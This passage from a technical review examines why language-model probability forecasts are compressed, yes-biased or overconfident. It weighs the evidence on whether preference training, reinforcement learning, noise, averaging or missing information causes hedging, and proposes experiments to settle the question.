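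In a hypothetical contest, the favourite has a 70% chance of winning and nine rivals have 3.3% each. A forecaster answers a separate question about each contender. In the compressed case, the forecaster knows the true chances but divides their log odds by √3, the reverse of the Bridgewater correction. In the yes-biased case, the forecaster adds 1.13 to the log odds of every answer.

| | True chance | Compressed | Yes-biased |
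|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite wins | 70% | 62% | 88% |
| Each rival wins | 3.3% | 12.5% | 9.6% |
| Total for all ten | 100% | 175% | 175% |
| Favourite after rescaling to 100% | 70% | 35% | 50% |
| "Favourite wins" plus "favourite does not win" | 100% | 100% | 145% |

Compression lowers the favourite's forecast by 8 points and raises each of the nine rivals' forecasts by 9 points, so the rivals' combined total rises from 30% to 113%. The excess over 100% grows with the number of contenders. For thirty equally matched teams, each with a 3.3% chance, the compressed forecasts would add up to 376%.

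Dividing every forecast by the total makes the forecasts consistent, but it lowers the favourite's forecast by 27 points to offset the errors in its rivals' forecasts. The favourite ends up at 35% when its true chance is 70%, and the error can't be seen from the rescaled forecasts alone. In the compressed case, multiplying the log odds by √3 before rescaling would restore all ten true chances, and the total would already be 100%.

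An analyst can't choose a correction from the total alone, since both faults produce 175%. Asking the opposite question as well, as Yang and colleagues did to test for yes-bias, can distinguish them. Compression moves a forecast and its opposite towards 50% by the same amount, so the two still add up to 100%. Yes-bias raises both, so they add up to more. If a model's pairs add up correctly but its sets of many outcomes total well over 100%, its forecasts are probably compressed. If the sets total less than 100%, the model is probably overconfident. The ten forecasts above would total 84% if the log odds had been multiplied by √3 instead of divided by it.

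*OptimismBench* (2026) uses pairs of this kind, asking models separately for the chance that something succeeds and the chance that it fails. Across seventeen models, the results depended much more on the model than on the language of the question, so one model's yes-bias does not reliably predict another's.

### GPT-5.1 on pairs and larger sets

Yuan and colleagues ran both kinds of check on GPT-5.1 with web search, using 1,587 questions from ForecastBench. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote an opposite for each question and, for some, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. GPT-5.1 then answered every question separately. The paper reports squared errors, and their square roots give the typical distance between a total and 100%.

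| Source of the question | A forecast and its opposite | Sets of three or more outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | 28 points | 35 points |
| Public datasets | 13 points | 57 points |

For both sources combined, the squared error for sets was 0.224, a typical miss of 47 percentage points. Squaring removes the sign, so the paper's figures don't show whether the totals were above or below 100%.

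The two sources show different patterns. Random error could explain the whole pattern on market questions. If each forecast is independently off by about 20 points, the total will typically be off by 28 points for a pair and 34 for a set of three. On dataset questions, the pairs imply errors of only about 9 points per forecast, and it would take about forty outcomes for random errors of that size to put a total off by 57 points. A yes-bias large enough to cause that error would probably have shown up in the pairs too.

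Compression or overconfidence is therefore the likelier explanation on dataset questions, and the sign of the errors would show which. If the totals were mostly above 100%, GPT-5.1 was giving too much probability to each narrow possibility, as the 2024 bots did. The inference is tentative because the researchers built sets for only about a quarter of the questions, and a few very bad totals can dominate a squared error. Correcting each forecast separately does not fix inconsistency, since Platt scaling made these errors about 28% larger.

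### Asking about all the outcomes together

The simplest way to avoid impossible totals is to show the model all the outcomes at once. Phil Godzin suspected that forecasting related questions together explained much of his bot's success in the fourth quarter of 2024. The next quarter, Metaculus began asking multiple-choice questions directly, so the answers had to be consistent.

In *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) likewise asked seven models for the chances of a home win, a draw and an away win in one answer. When the three chances added up to slightly more or less than 100%, their program rescaled them and recorded that it had done so. Keeping this record is good practice because the original total is evidence about the model's calibration, which would otherwise be lost in rescaling.

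Some systems check only whether the total is too high. *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (2025) describes one that keeps the combined probability of competing outcomes from exceeding 100%. This limit can reveal inflated long shots, but not an overconfident model whose forecasts total 84%.

Forecasts that add up to 100% can still be wrong. A model shown all ten contenders might underrate the favourite at 35% and overrate each rival at about 7%. If forecasts are required to add up, they can only be tested by comparing them with outcomes.

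### Round numbers and the lowest forecasts

One Metaculus bot maker noticed forecasts in steps of 5 or 10 points. Such rounding can inflate long shots even when the model's judgement is sound. If a model correctly judges the favourite's chance to be 70% and each of the nine rivals' to be 3.3%, rounding to the nearest 5% raises each rival to 5% and the total to 115%. Rounding to the nearest 10% reduces every rival to zero and the total to 70%. Rounding can therefore make a model look compressed or overconfident, depending on the size of the steps.

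*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) included a prompt telling models not to favour round numbers unnecessarily. More precise forecasts are only useful if the model can judge probabilities that precisely. Replacing every 5% with 4.7% would avoid the round number without improving the forecasts.

Models sometimes use the ends of the scale, as DeepSeek did when it answered 0 and 100 on the cancer trials. But a model that never goes below 1% will overestimate the combined chance of very unlikely outcomes when an event has many of them. In a race with 60 outsiders, it must give them at least 60% in total, even if their combined chance of winning is 5%.

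Kalshi's prices have the same limit, because contracts trade in whole cents from 1 to 99. A contract with a real chance of 0.2% can't trade below 1 cent, and anyone who buys it at that price loses 80% of their stake on average. This minimum probably contributes to the heavy losses that Bürgi and colleagues found at prices below 10 cents, a range that includes about a third of the prices in their data. A model copying Kalshi therefore can't use the price to distinguish a 1 in 100 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance.

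## Does training on human preferences cause hedging?

There is little evidence for the common and plausible explanation that preference training compresses forecasts by teaching models to be cautious. The researchers who proposed it did not compare a model's forecasts before and after such training. Others have compared base and tuned models, mostly on exam questions, and usually found that tuning made the models more confident. On uncertain outcomes, the results are mixed and depend on how the researchers obtained the probability.

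### Who blames the training

Alur and colleagues say hedging is "likely" a product of RLHF. They report that models often answer 95% when an outcome is certain, with reasoning such as "unexpected things might happen, and we need to be safe". Their source for the link to RLHF is a general survey of the method, not an experiment on forecasts.

Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training causes hedging, but all 14 models they tested were already instruction-tuned, so they had no untuned model for comparison. When Metaculus reported that the 2024 bots' forecasts stayed closer to 50% than the professionals' did, one reader suggested that tuning was the cause and that base models should be better calibrated. Metaculus replied that it had not yet found an entrant who claimed to have used one.

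Nel found overconfidence and attributed it to the same kind of training. If preference training can explain both compression and overconfidence, finding either one in a tuned model is weak evidence of what caused it.

### What the Bridgewater evidence shows

Alur and colleagues support their claim with two excerpts from the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. In one, o3 estimates the chance that an index of American corporate bonds will rise over a month. It cites the fact that such indices rose in about 61% of past months, starts from 62%, and lowers this to 60% after listing risks such as the Federal Reserve keeping interest rates high. The index rose, but events with a 60% chance usually happen, and 60% is almost exactly the historical rate.

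The other excerpt is a better example of hedging. The question was whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later. The record had stood for 14 years, but the Paris Olympics were about to begin, and o3 noted that records tend to be broken at major meets. It then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% "to hedge these low-but-non-zero unknowns".

Both changes are small. Multiplying the log odds by 1.21 would undo the first, and multiplying them by 1.12 would undo the second. The system multiplies them by √3, which turns 97% into 99.8%, well past o3's initial estimate. Alur and colleagues chose these excerpts to illustrate hedging and do not report how often o3's reasoning moved a forecast away from 50%.

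Their example of a true 85% stated as 60% implies a much larger error than the one they correct. Correcting 60% to 85% takes a log-odds multiplier of 4.3, which would also turn a 10% forecast into about 1 chance in 12,000. With a multiplier of √3, the stated forecast would have to be 73% to be corrected to 85%.

The stronger evidence is that extremising improved the system's Brier score. This suggests that the forecasts were compressed before the correction, but missing information, random error and averaging could also have compressed them. These other causes are plausible because the superforecasters' median forecasts also benefited from extremising, though the superforecasters had not been trained with RLHF. When Alur and colleagues applied the same kind of correction to those forecasts, the best multiplier was 1.72, compared with 2.27 for their system. The system's higher multiplier may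 partly reflect extra hedging by the models, but the two groups also differed in their information and in how their forecasts were combined.

### What preference training rewards

In the usual form of RLHF, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer a score R. Its predicted probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is

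1 / (1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂)).

The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score higher, often using proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A simpler method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the language model on the pairs without a separate reward model.

If people prefer answers that sound sure, the reward model will learn to score them higher. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested for this by making two copies of existing answers and adding a random confidence rating to the end of each, from 7 to 10 on one copy and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the higher rating above the other, even when people had rejected the answer. Suppose the higher rating adds 0.5 to the score. By the formula, the reward model then predicts that people would choose that copy 62% of the time, although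 the answers are otherwise identical.

Leng and colleagues also compared models before and after preference training on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. They asked each model to rate its confidence from 0 to 10. The ratings were fairly spread out before preference training and mostly near the top of the scale afterwards, both for a Llama 3 model trained with PPO and for a Tulu 2 model trained with DPO. The earlier versions had already learned to follow instructions, so this comparison isolates preference training better than one that starts from a base model.

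Leng and colleagues retrained the reward model to favour high confidence ratings on good answers and low ones on bad answers. On a set of school maths problems, a Llama 3 model trained with the new reward had a calibration error 6.4 percentage points lower than one trained in the ordinary way, and was slightly more accurate. This is fairly strong evidence that the reward model's bias towards high confidence causes some of the overconfidence.

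The experiment doesn't show how the same reward models would score a forecast. Raters can often check the answer to a maths problem, but before the event they can only judge whether a forecast sounds reasonable. They might think "There is a 60% chance, although much could change" sounds wiser than "There is a 95% chance". If so, preference training could teach models to express high confidence about facts and caution about the future.

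Leng and colleagues' method could easily test whether a reward model favours hedging. A researcher would take written forecasts of both likely and unlikely events, change only the final probability, and see which version the reward model scores higher. If it scores 70% above 90% for likely events and 30% above 10% for unlikely ones, it is rewarding hedging. If it scores the higher probability above the lower one in both cases, it is rewarding yes-bias.

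### Exam questions before and after tuning

The idea that tuning harms calibration goes back to work from 2022 and 2023. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) cites Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) for the finding that RLHF can miscalibrate a model by "collapsing" its output distribution, or concentrating probability on fewer answers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also cites the GPT-4 report as evidence that tuning harms calibration even when accuracy improves, and adds that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Leng and colleagues cite Tian and colleagues (2023) among several groups who found models overconfident when they state their confidence in words or numbers.

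Newer tests on open models gave similar results. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and tuned versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The tuned versions were more accurate but worse calibrated. The study ran each tuned model with and without chat formatting, because the format itself can affect confidence. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as a user's.

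*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed one 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu 3, through every stage of its training. Tülu 3 starts as a Llama 3.1 base model and first learns to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning). It then goes through direct preference optimization (DPO) and finally reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The study counted answers that were both confident and wrong.

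| Stage | Confident errors | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 62 | about 0.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 1.2% |
| After DPO | 621 | 2.8% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 852 | 3.8% |

DPO added more errors than either of the other two stages, but fewer than the two combined. A reader who compared only the first and last versions would therefore have blamed preference training for the whole change, when the other stages caused more than half of it. The error count is also weaker evidence than a calibration curve, because a model that gives more confident answers overall will make more confident errors even if it stays calibrated.

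Most of these studies measure the probability a model assigns to an answer token, such as "B", rather than a number it writes. Tuning seems to concentrate these token probabilities, contrary to the suggestion that it flattens them. In the Tülu 3 models, the distribution over the first token became more concentrated at each stage.

A more concentrated token distribution makes forecasts vary less between runs but doesn't necessarily make them more extreme. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, show how much the probability of a model choosing an answer can differ from the probability it states. They asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 calls, but correctly gave 70% and 30% when asked to describe the distribution.

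That description was easy because the prompt had supplied the figures. In a harder test, the model had to estimate how Americans had answered 100 survey questions. It did this in two ways, by answering as 100 different people and by estimating the percentages directly. The direct estimates were less than half as far from the real results as the counts of the simulated answers.

Jang and colleagues also found that tuned models were worse than their base versions at choosing answers in the requested proportions. One of the tuned models was Mistral 7B, which its developers say was tuned without RLHF. Training on human preferences is therefore not necessary for this kind of collapse.

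### Confidence in an answer and the chance of an event

A model could be overconfident on exams and also hedge its forecasts. A well-informed model should be nearly certain of the answer to an exam question, but even the best-informed forecaster can't be certain how an election or a trial will turn out, so the correct probability may be 60%. A model could learn to sound sure of the facts it knows and careful about anything in the future.

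If preference training raised confidence on yes-or-no questions about events as it does on exams, it would push forecasts away from 50%. It could therefore cause hedging only if the model responds differently when asked for an event's probability than when asked for its confidence in an answer.

In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) found that the form of the request does matter. They gave models ten facts, such as age and occupation, about each of 160,000 people in the American census survey and asked whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. The task resembles a forecast because the facts leave the answer uncertain, but it isn't one, since the income was already fixed.

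Cruz and colleagues obtained each probability in two ways. They asked a multiple-choice question and compared the token probabilities of the two answers, and they also asked for the chance as a number between 0 and 1. The table gives the ECE for the eight models they tested in both base and tuned versions.

| Model | Token probability, base | Token probability, tuned | Stated probability, base | Stated probability, tuned |
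|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| Yi 34B | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.24 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Gemma 2B | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

The base models' token probabilities stayed close to 50% and were generally underconfident, while the tuned models' were often near 0 or 1 and were overconfident. For Llama 3 70B, average confidence was 7 points below accuracy in the base version and 22 points above it in the tuned version. The compression therefore existed before tuning, and tuning replaced it with overconfidence.

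Some of that early compression may arise because Cruz and colleagues asked each question with the answers in both orders and averaged the results. If a base model gives 70% to whichever answer is labelled A, each answer averages 50%, whatever information the model has about the person.

The pattern reversed for stated probabilities. The base models tended to be overconfident, and the tuned models had little bias in either direction on average. This is the best evidence here that tuning makes stated forecasts more cautious. But the tuned models were cautious only compared with the overconfident base models, so the result doesn't show that tuning causes compression.

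The effect was also inconsistent. Cruz and colleagues conclude that tuning generally improves the calibration of stated probabilities, but on the income question it lowered the error for four models and raised it for the other four. Mistral 7B improved the most. Jang and colleagues report that the version they tested was tuned without RLHF. If the same is true of the version Cruz and colleagues used, learning to follow instructions may be enough to produce the improvement. A base model that has never learned to answer questions may be bad at writing down a sensible number.

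### Tests closer to forecasting

*Is Capability a Liability?* (Merrill, Lee and Karger, 2026) compared base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 on numerical forecasts. Merrill and colleagues gave each model 60 daily counts from the early, rising part of a simulated epidemic and had it continue the series ten times. In the simulation, a public health intervention later made cases peak and fall. They scored the continuations with a measure that extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts.

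At 16 steps ahead, the base and tuned versions did about equally well. At 210 steps, the tuned version had at least ten times the error of the base version in 41% of the epidemics for the 70-billion-parameter model and 63% for the 405-billion-parameter model. On series that grew linearly before falling, tuning made almost no difference. More generally, Merrill and colleagues found that stronger models' high-end estimates followed exponential growth further upwards. This looks more like overcommitting to a trend than hedging.

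The result may not carry over to yes-or-no questions. Merrill and colleagues found that, in forecasts about a simulated strategy game, stronger models did worse on long-range numerical questions but better on the matching yes-or-no questions. They also warn that comparing the base and tuned versions of Llama does not isolate RLHF, because Meta's tuning also includes instruction training and safety filtering, and Meta does not release the versions in between.

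*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) tested how well language models predict people's choices in games. In games with several rounds, base models won almost ten comparisons with their tuned versions for every one they lost. The study suggests that tuned models predict the behaviour people approve of, which may differ from what people actually do. But it measured correlation, which can't detect compression because it would stay the same if a model moved every prediction halfway towards the average.

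Tests of recent tuned models don't show a consistent tendency to hedge either. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) tested several systems on 126 Polymarket questions. Qwen3.6 gave 42% of its forecasts more than 80% confidence, and 77% of those were right. GPT-5.5 gave 34% of its forecasts that much confidence, and 79% of those were right. Both models were right slightly less often than their stated confidence, whereas hedged forecasts would have been right more often. With about 50 forecasts in each group, the true figures could be more than 10 points higher or lower.

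Some evidence points in the other direction. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120b used low probabilities much more often after further training on resolved questions, and its calibration improved. The released model, which had already been tuned, was therefore probably giving too few low forecasts. Either hedging or yes-bias would explain this.

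### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths and coding, could also affect a modern model's forecasts, as well as preference training. It is central to reasoning models like o3, so we can't tell from an o3 trace which stage of training made the model cautious.

In its simplest form, this training gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) points out that this reward doesn't distinguish a confident error from a cautious guess, so calibration can get worse while accuracy improves. A model that is 55% sure of an answer gets the same expected reward whether it writes "55% sure" or "99% sure". According to Kalai and colleagues (2025), cited in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, many benchmarks have a similar flaw,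 because they give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing always the better strategy.

The stage-by-stage studies fit this account. Confident errors in Tülu 3 rose by 37% at this stage. Jang and colleagues measured how far the choices of another open model, OLMo 2, were from the requested proportions at each stage of the same training sequence, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The distance rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning with checkable answers.

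Even a reward for accurate probabilities can lead to overconfidence if the training algorithm distorts it. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) trained models to predict chance outcomes with a reward based on the logarithmic score. Models trained with the popular algorithm GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with PPO stayed well calibrated. The study attributes the overconfidence to a step in GRPO that rescales rewards within each group of answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) also reports that standard GRPO updates can produce extreme overconfidence on real forecasting questions.

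These results make compression in a reasoning model harder to explain by its training alone. If preference training taught o3 to hedge, the hedging must have persisted through further training of a kind that tends to increase confidence.

### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test would compare versions of one model from every stage of training on the same forecasting questions. Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are good candidates because their developers have released the versions from intermediate stages. The questions should concern events after the base model's training data ends. Each version should read the same fixed set of news articles, since a tuned model that searches better would otherwise have an advantage unrelated to caution.

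The researcher would record both the stated probability and the token probabilities of Yes and No. Stated probabilities are hard to get from base models, which often don't follow instructions about format. Merrill and colleagues avoided this problem by having the models continue a list of numbers. For event questions, the prompt could begin with several worked examples that each end in a probability. The model's forecasts may become as cautious or extreme as those in the examples, so the researcher should give every version the same examples and repeat the test with a different set. The researcher should also run tuned versions with and without the conversation format. *Mapping from Meaning* found the tuned version of Llama 2 more sensitive to wording than the base version, so the researcher should also try several wordings of each question.

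The calibration slope is the main result, and the researcher should fit it to single forecasts before averaging them. A rise in the slope wouldn't prove hedging, because better discrimination can also raise it. If the tuned version uses the same numbers as the base model but picks the right side of 50% more often, its forecasts can become compressed without moving closer to 50%. A model that hedges might lower its forecast from 90% to 70% for events that happen 85% of the time, which would raise the slope from 0.8 to 2.0.

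The researcher can distinguish these cases by also measuring AUROC and the average distance of the forecasts from 50% in log odds.

| Effect of preference training | Distance from 50% | AUROC | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging | Falls | Unchanged | Rises |
| Better discrimination with the same numbers | Unchanged | Rises | Rises |
| More confidence without better discrimination | Rises | Unchanged | Falls |

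The report should also include the intercept, in case the training causes yes-bias. With 1,000 independent questions and calibrated forecasts around 20% and 80%, the slope at each stage would be uncertain by about ±0.11, which is precise enough to detect a change of 0.3 between stages.

A change at the DPO stage could still come from extra training in general. One control would give the model the same amount of extra training on example answers, without preference pairs. Another would adapt a technique from Jang and colleagues, who took the weight change produced by tuning and added part of it, or slightly more than all of it, to the earlier model. The more of the change they added, the further the model's choices moved from the requested proportions. If preference training causes hedging, stated probabilities should move steadily towards 50% as more of the DPO change is added.

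Open models of this size may not behave like the larger commercial models that people use for forecasting, and DPO may not have the same effect as RLHF with a separate reward model. OpenAI could run the same comparison on o3 if it has kept the versions from each stage of training.

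## Noise, missing information and averaging as causes of compression

Forecasts can be compressed even if a model wasn't trained to hedge. Averaging forecasts that rely on different evidence can compress the result, and so can random error near the ends of the scale. A lack of information also keeps forecasts away from 0% and 100%, but then the caution is correct. Most of the theory comes from research on human forecasters, who have the same problems.

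### Averaging forecasters who know different things

Suppose an event starts at even odds and two forecasters each find a different clue. Each clue is three times as likely to turn up if the event is going to happen as if it isn't, so both forecasters say 75%, and their average is also 75%. But if the clues are independent, someone who had both would multiply 3 by 3 to get odds of 9 to 1, and say 90%.

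Suppose the two forecasters do this for many events, each saying 75% or 25% depending on their own clue. Each is perfectly calibrated, with a slope of 1. When both say 75%, however, the event happens 90% of the time, so their average has a slope of 2. The average is still more accurate than either forecaster, with a Brier score of 0.164 against 0.188. Doubling the average's log odds improves the score to 0.150.

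Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, cite a 2010 result by Ranjan and Gneiting that averages of differing calibrated forecasts are necessarily underconfident. They show that the right correction depends on how much information the forecasters share. If two forecasters at 75% had both found the same clue, 75% would be correct. If ten forecasters at 75% each had an independent clue, and the odds were even before any clues, the combined odds would be 59,049 to 1. Ten runs of one model on the same articles might together justify little more than 75%.

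Corrections of this kind work on real forecasts. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) used a formula with one adjustable parameter to combine the forecasts of over 1,300 experts on 69 geopolitical events. The formula beat several widely used methods.

Averaging pulls forecasts towards the base rate, which may be far from 50%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) therefore recommend moving an average away from the base rate. If the base rate is 20% and two forecasters with independent evidence both say 30%, their combined evidence supports 42%. Moving their 30% average away from 50% would wrongly lower it.

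### Random error near the ends of the scale

If nine runs of a model give 99% and one gives 50%, their mean is 94%. A stray run can lower this mean a lot but can't raise it much, because probabilities stop at 100%. *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives this as one reason that averages need extremising. The other is that forecasters have different evidence.

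Comparing the mean with the median and the average in log odds may help distinguish noise from unshared evidence. In the example with ten runs, the median is still 99% and the average in log odds is 98%, so the stray run has little effect on either. Unshared evidence compresses all three measures. In the example with two clues, they are all 75%.

Alur and colleagues' results on the Bridgewater system suggest that stray runs explain little of its compression. On one set of ForecastBench questions, the mean of ten runs had a Brier score of 0.1140 and the median had 0.1138. Extremising the mean improved its score much more, to 0.1076. But removing stray runs near the ends of the scale would barely change the Brier score, since correcting a forecast from 94% to 99% for an event with a 99% chance improves the expected score by only about 0.002.

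Their figures also show how much the runs varied, because on any question the average Brier score of the single runs equals the score of their mean plus the variance of the runs. A single run scored 0.1182 and the mean of the ten runs scored about 0.114, so the variance was about 0.0042, and runs typically differed from their mean by 6 or 7 percentage points. Random error of that size around 80% would lower the mean forecast by only about one point. This variance would not include an error that all ten runs share, perhaps because they found the same misleading article.

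GPT-5.1 was noisier in a later test by Yuan and colleagues. Averaging ten runs improved its Brier score from 0.152 to 0.142, which implies that runs typically differed from their mean by about 10 percentage points. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, and averaging reduced the squared deviation from that total by 76%. If the random errors were independent across runs, they caused about 85% of the original squared deviation.

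Averaging is therefore worth doing even though it can compress forecasts. Averaging five runs removes 80% of the random variance and averaging fifteen removes 93%, which fits Alur and colleagues' finding that accuracy improved sharply up to five runs and only modestly after that. Choosing one of the runs avoids the compression but keeps most of the noise. When Alur and colleagues had a model pick the best of ten forecasts, its picks scored 0.1191, hardly better than the 0.1199 of an unaggregated forecast in the same comparison.

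### How the same forecasts can look too bold and too cautious

Psychological studies of how people revise their opinions generally found them too cautious, which seemed to contradict calibration studies that generally found them overconfident. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data. Judgements looked cautious when grouped by the correct probability and overconfident when grouped by the stated one, and random error can cause both patterns.

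For example, suppose a forecaster can answer only 10%, 50% or 90%. Random error moves a third of the answers up one step and a third down one step, except that answers can't go below 10% or above 90%. The forecaster judges 900 events, of which 300 have a true chance of 10%, 300 have a true chance of 50% and 300 have a true chance of 90%.

| True chance | Times it says 10% | Times it says 50% | Times it says 90% | Average forecast |
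|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 100 | 0 | 23% |
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 90% | 0 | 100 | 200 | 77% |
| **Share of events that happen** | 23% | 50% | 77% | |

Events with a true chance of 90% receive an average forecast of 77%, which looks too cautious. The same forecasts look overconfident when grouped by forecast value, because events forecast at 90% happen 77% of the time.

Someone acting on a forecast knows the stated probability but not the true one, so calibration should be judged by stated probability. By that standard this forecaster is overconfident, with a slope of 0.54. Comparing forecasts with market prices is closer to grouping them by true probability, so random error alone could make a model look conservative in Yang and colleagues' plot of forecasts against Kalshi prices.

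Harvey (1997) objected that supporters of this account seemed to mean something different by "overconfidence" from what psychologists had set out to explain. The distinction matters less to a user, because 90% forecasts that come true 77% of the time are misleading whether the cause is bias or noise. The remedy may differ, though, since averaging reduces noise but not consistent bias.

The example also shows how single runs can be too extreme while their average is not extreme enough. If the forecaster judges each event many times, the random errors cancel out and the average forecast is 23%, 50% or 77%. Events with an average of 77% happen 90% of the time, so the slope becomes 1.85. A correction fitted to these averages would turn a single forecast of 90% into 98%, although events given 90% in a single run happen only 77% of the time.

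Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They multiplied the log odds of GPT-5.1's forecasts by √3, the correction that had helped Bridgewater's averages, and this made the Brier score 1.7% worse. They seem to have corrected a single run, since their formula uses one and the uncorrected score matches a single run's, although an appendix calls the input an ensemble mean. The result makes strong compression in single runs unlikely, but it doesn't prove that they were overconfident, because √3 would also be too much for slightly compressed forecasts.

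### Missing information

A model that can't read the news should usually forecast near the base rate, but models don't always do so. Without search, the Bridgewater system had a Brier score of about 0.36, which is what a forecaster would get by always saying 83% or 17% and being right half the time. The system must therefore have made many forecasts far from 50% without the evidence to justify them.

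A calibrated model can become compressed when it is given news. Suppose that without news a model forecasts either 60% or 40% and picks the right side 60% of the time, so it is calibrated. With news, it picks the right side 90% of the time. If its forecasts move to 90% and 10%, it remains calibrated. If they move only to 75% and 25%, it discriminates better than before but reacts too weakly to the news, and its calibration slope is 2.

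### The Bayesian sampler

Psychologists have also proposed that shading estimates towards 50% is a sensible response to having few examples. *The Bayesian Sampler* (Zhu, Sanborn and Chater, 2020) argues that people judge a chance by remembering or imagining a few cases. Someone at a village fair might imagine throwing one ball at a coconut and knocking it down. That single success would imply that success is certain, which is too extreme a conclusion from so little evidence.

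The theory holds that people allow for this with a general prior belief about probabilities. In effect, they add β imaginary successes and β imaginary failures to the sample. With M successes in N cases, the estimate is

(M + β) / (N + 2β).

If β is 1, one success in one case gives an estimate of 67%, and nine successes in ten cases give 83%. Estimates from larger samples need less adjustment towards 50%.

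These estimates can be calibrated even though they avoid the extremes. If β is 1 and true chances are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, events given 67% happen two-thirds of the time. But averaging repeated estimates of the same event gives a compressed forecast. If the event has a 90% chance, someone who imagines one case for each estimate will say 67% about nine times in ten and 33% otherwise, for an average of about 63%.

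### A test on language models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for this kind of shading. They used 24 pairs of events, half about the weather in England on a random day in 2025 and half about political, economic and technological developments, such as Britain and Greece leaving the European Union. Each model gave separate probabilities for the two events and for combinations such as "A and B", "A or B" and "B and not A". They prompted the models to reply with only a number.

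Zhu and Griffiths combined the answers into sums that should equal zero. One was

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B).

It adds two probabilities and subtracts two, so any constant shading cancels. Another was

P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B).

This sum adds two of the model's probabilities and subtracts one. If the model pulls all three towards 50% as the Bayesian sampler predicts, the sum will be β/(N + 2β). A model that answered 50% to everything would get 0.5. Sums that add two more probabilities than they subtract should be twice as far from zero as this one.

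All four models showed this pattern, as people do in similar experiments. The larger model in each family had results closer to zero. Zhu and Griffiths also asked each question five times at a higher randomness setting. The answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale, as the theory predicts.

The results fit the Bayesian sampler, but Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge that they fit equally well with a rival theory in which random errors corrupt the remembered or imagined cases. Yes-bias could also explain the sums, since adding five points to every answer would produce a surplus that grows in the same way. The repeated answers help somewhat to distinguish yes-bias from the two theories, because yes-bias would not keep high forecasts away from 100%.

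Zhu and Griffiths suspect that the shading comes from training models to predict the next word. They didn't compare models before and after preference training, so they can't rule out that it contributed. They also didn't compare the forecasts with outcomes, so the experiment can't show whether the models were calibrated.

Newer models may have a different problem. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models followed another rule of probability, that an event's overall chance must equal the weighted average of its chances under each possible circumstance. The least coherent model was about 4.5 times worse than the most coherent. Persistent errors were specific to particular items and unrelated to the length of the model's reasoning. These errors look more like mistakes about particular situations than a general pull towards 50%.

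### Learning from human text

Models might also learn compressed probabilities from the people whose writing they train on. People often overestimate small chances and underestimate large ones. In one experiment, *Probabilistic causal reasoning under time pressure* found that people's answers were on average 4.9 percentage points closer to 50% than the correct answers.

However, there is little evidence that models learn this tendency from text. Zhu, Sanborn and Chater fitted a distribution to data on how often phrases such as "doubtful" and "likely" appear in a large collection of British writing and what probabilities people assigned to them. Most of the distribution's weight was near 0% and 100%, so a model that copied these frequencies would often give extreme forecasts. The base models that Cruz and colleagues tested, which had learned mainly from text, also tended to be overconfident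 when they stated probabilities. Neither result rules out the explanation.

### Comparing the Bridgewater system with superforecasters

Extremising also improved the superforecasters' median, so an improvement from extremising doesn't show that preference training caused the compression. The best multiplier for the median, 1.72, turns a forecast of 75% into 87%, while the Bridgewater system's 2.27 turns it into 92%.

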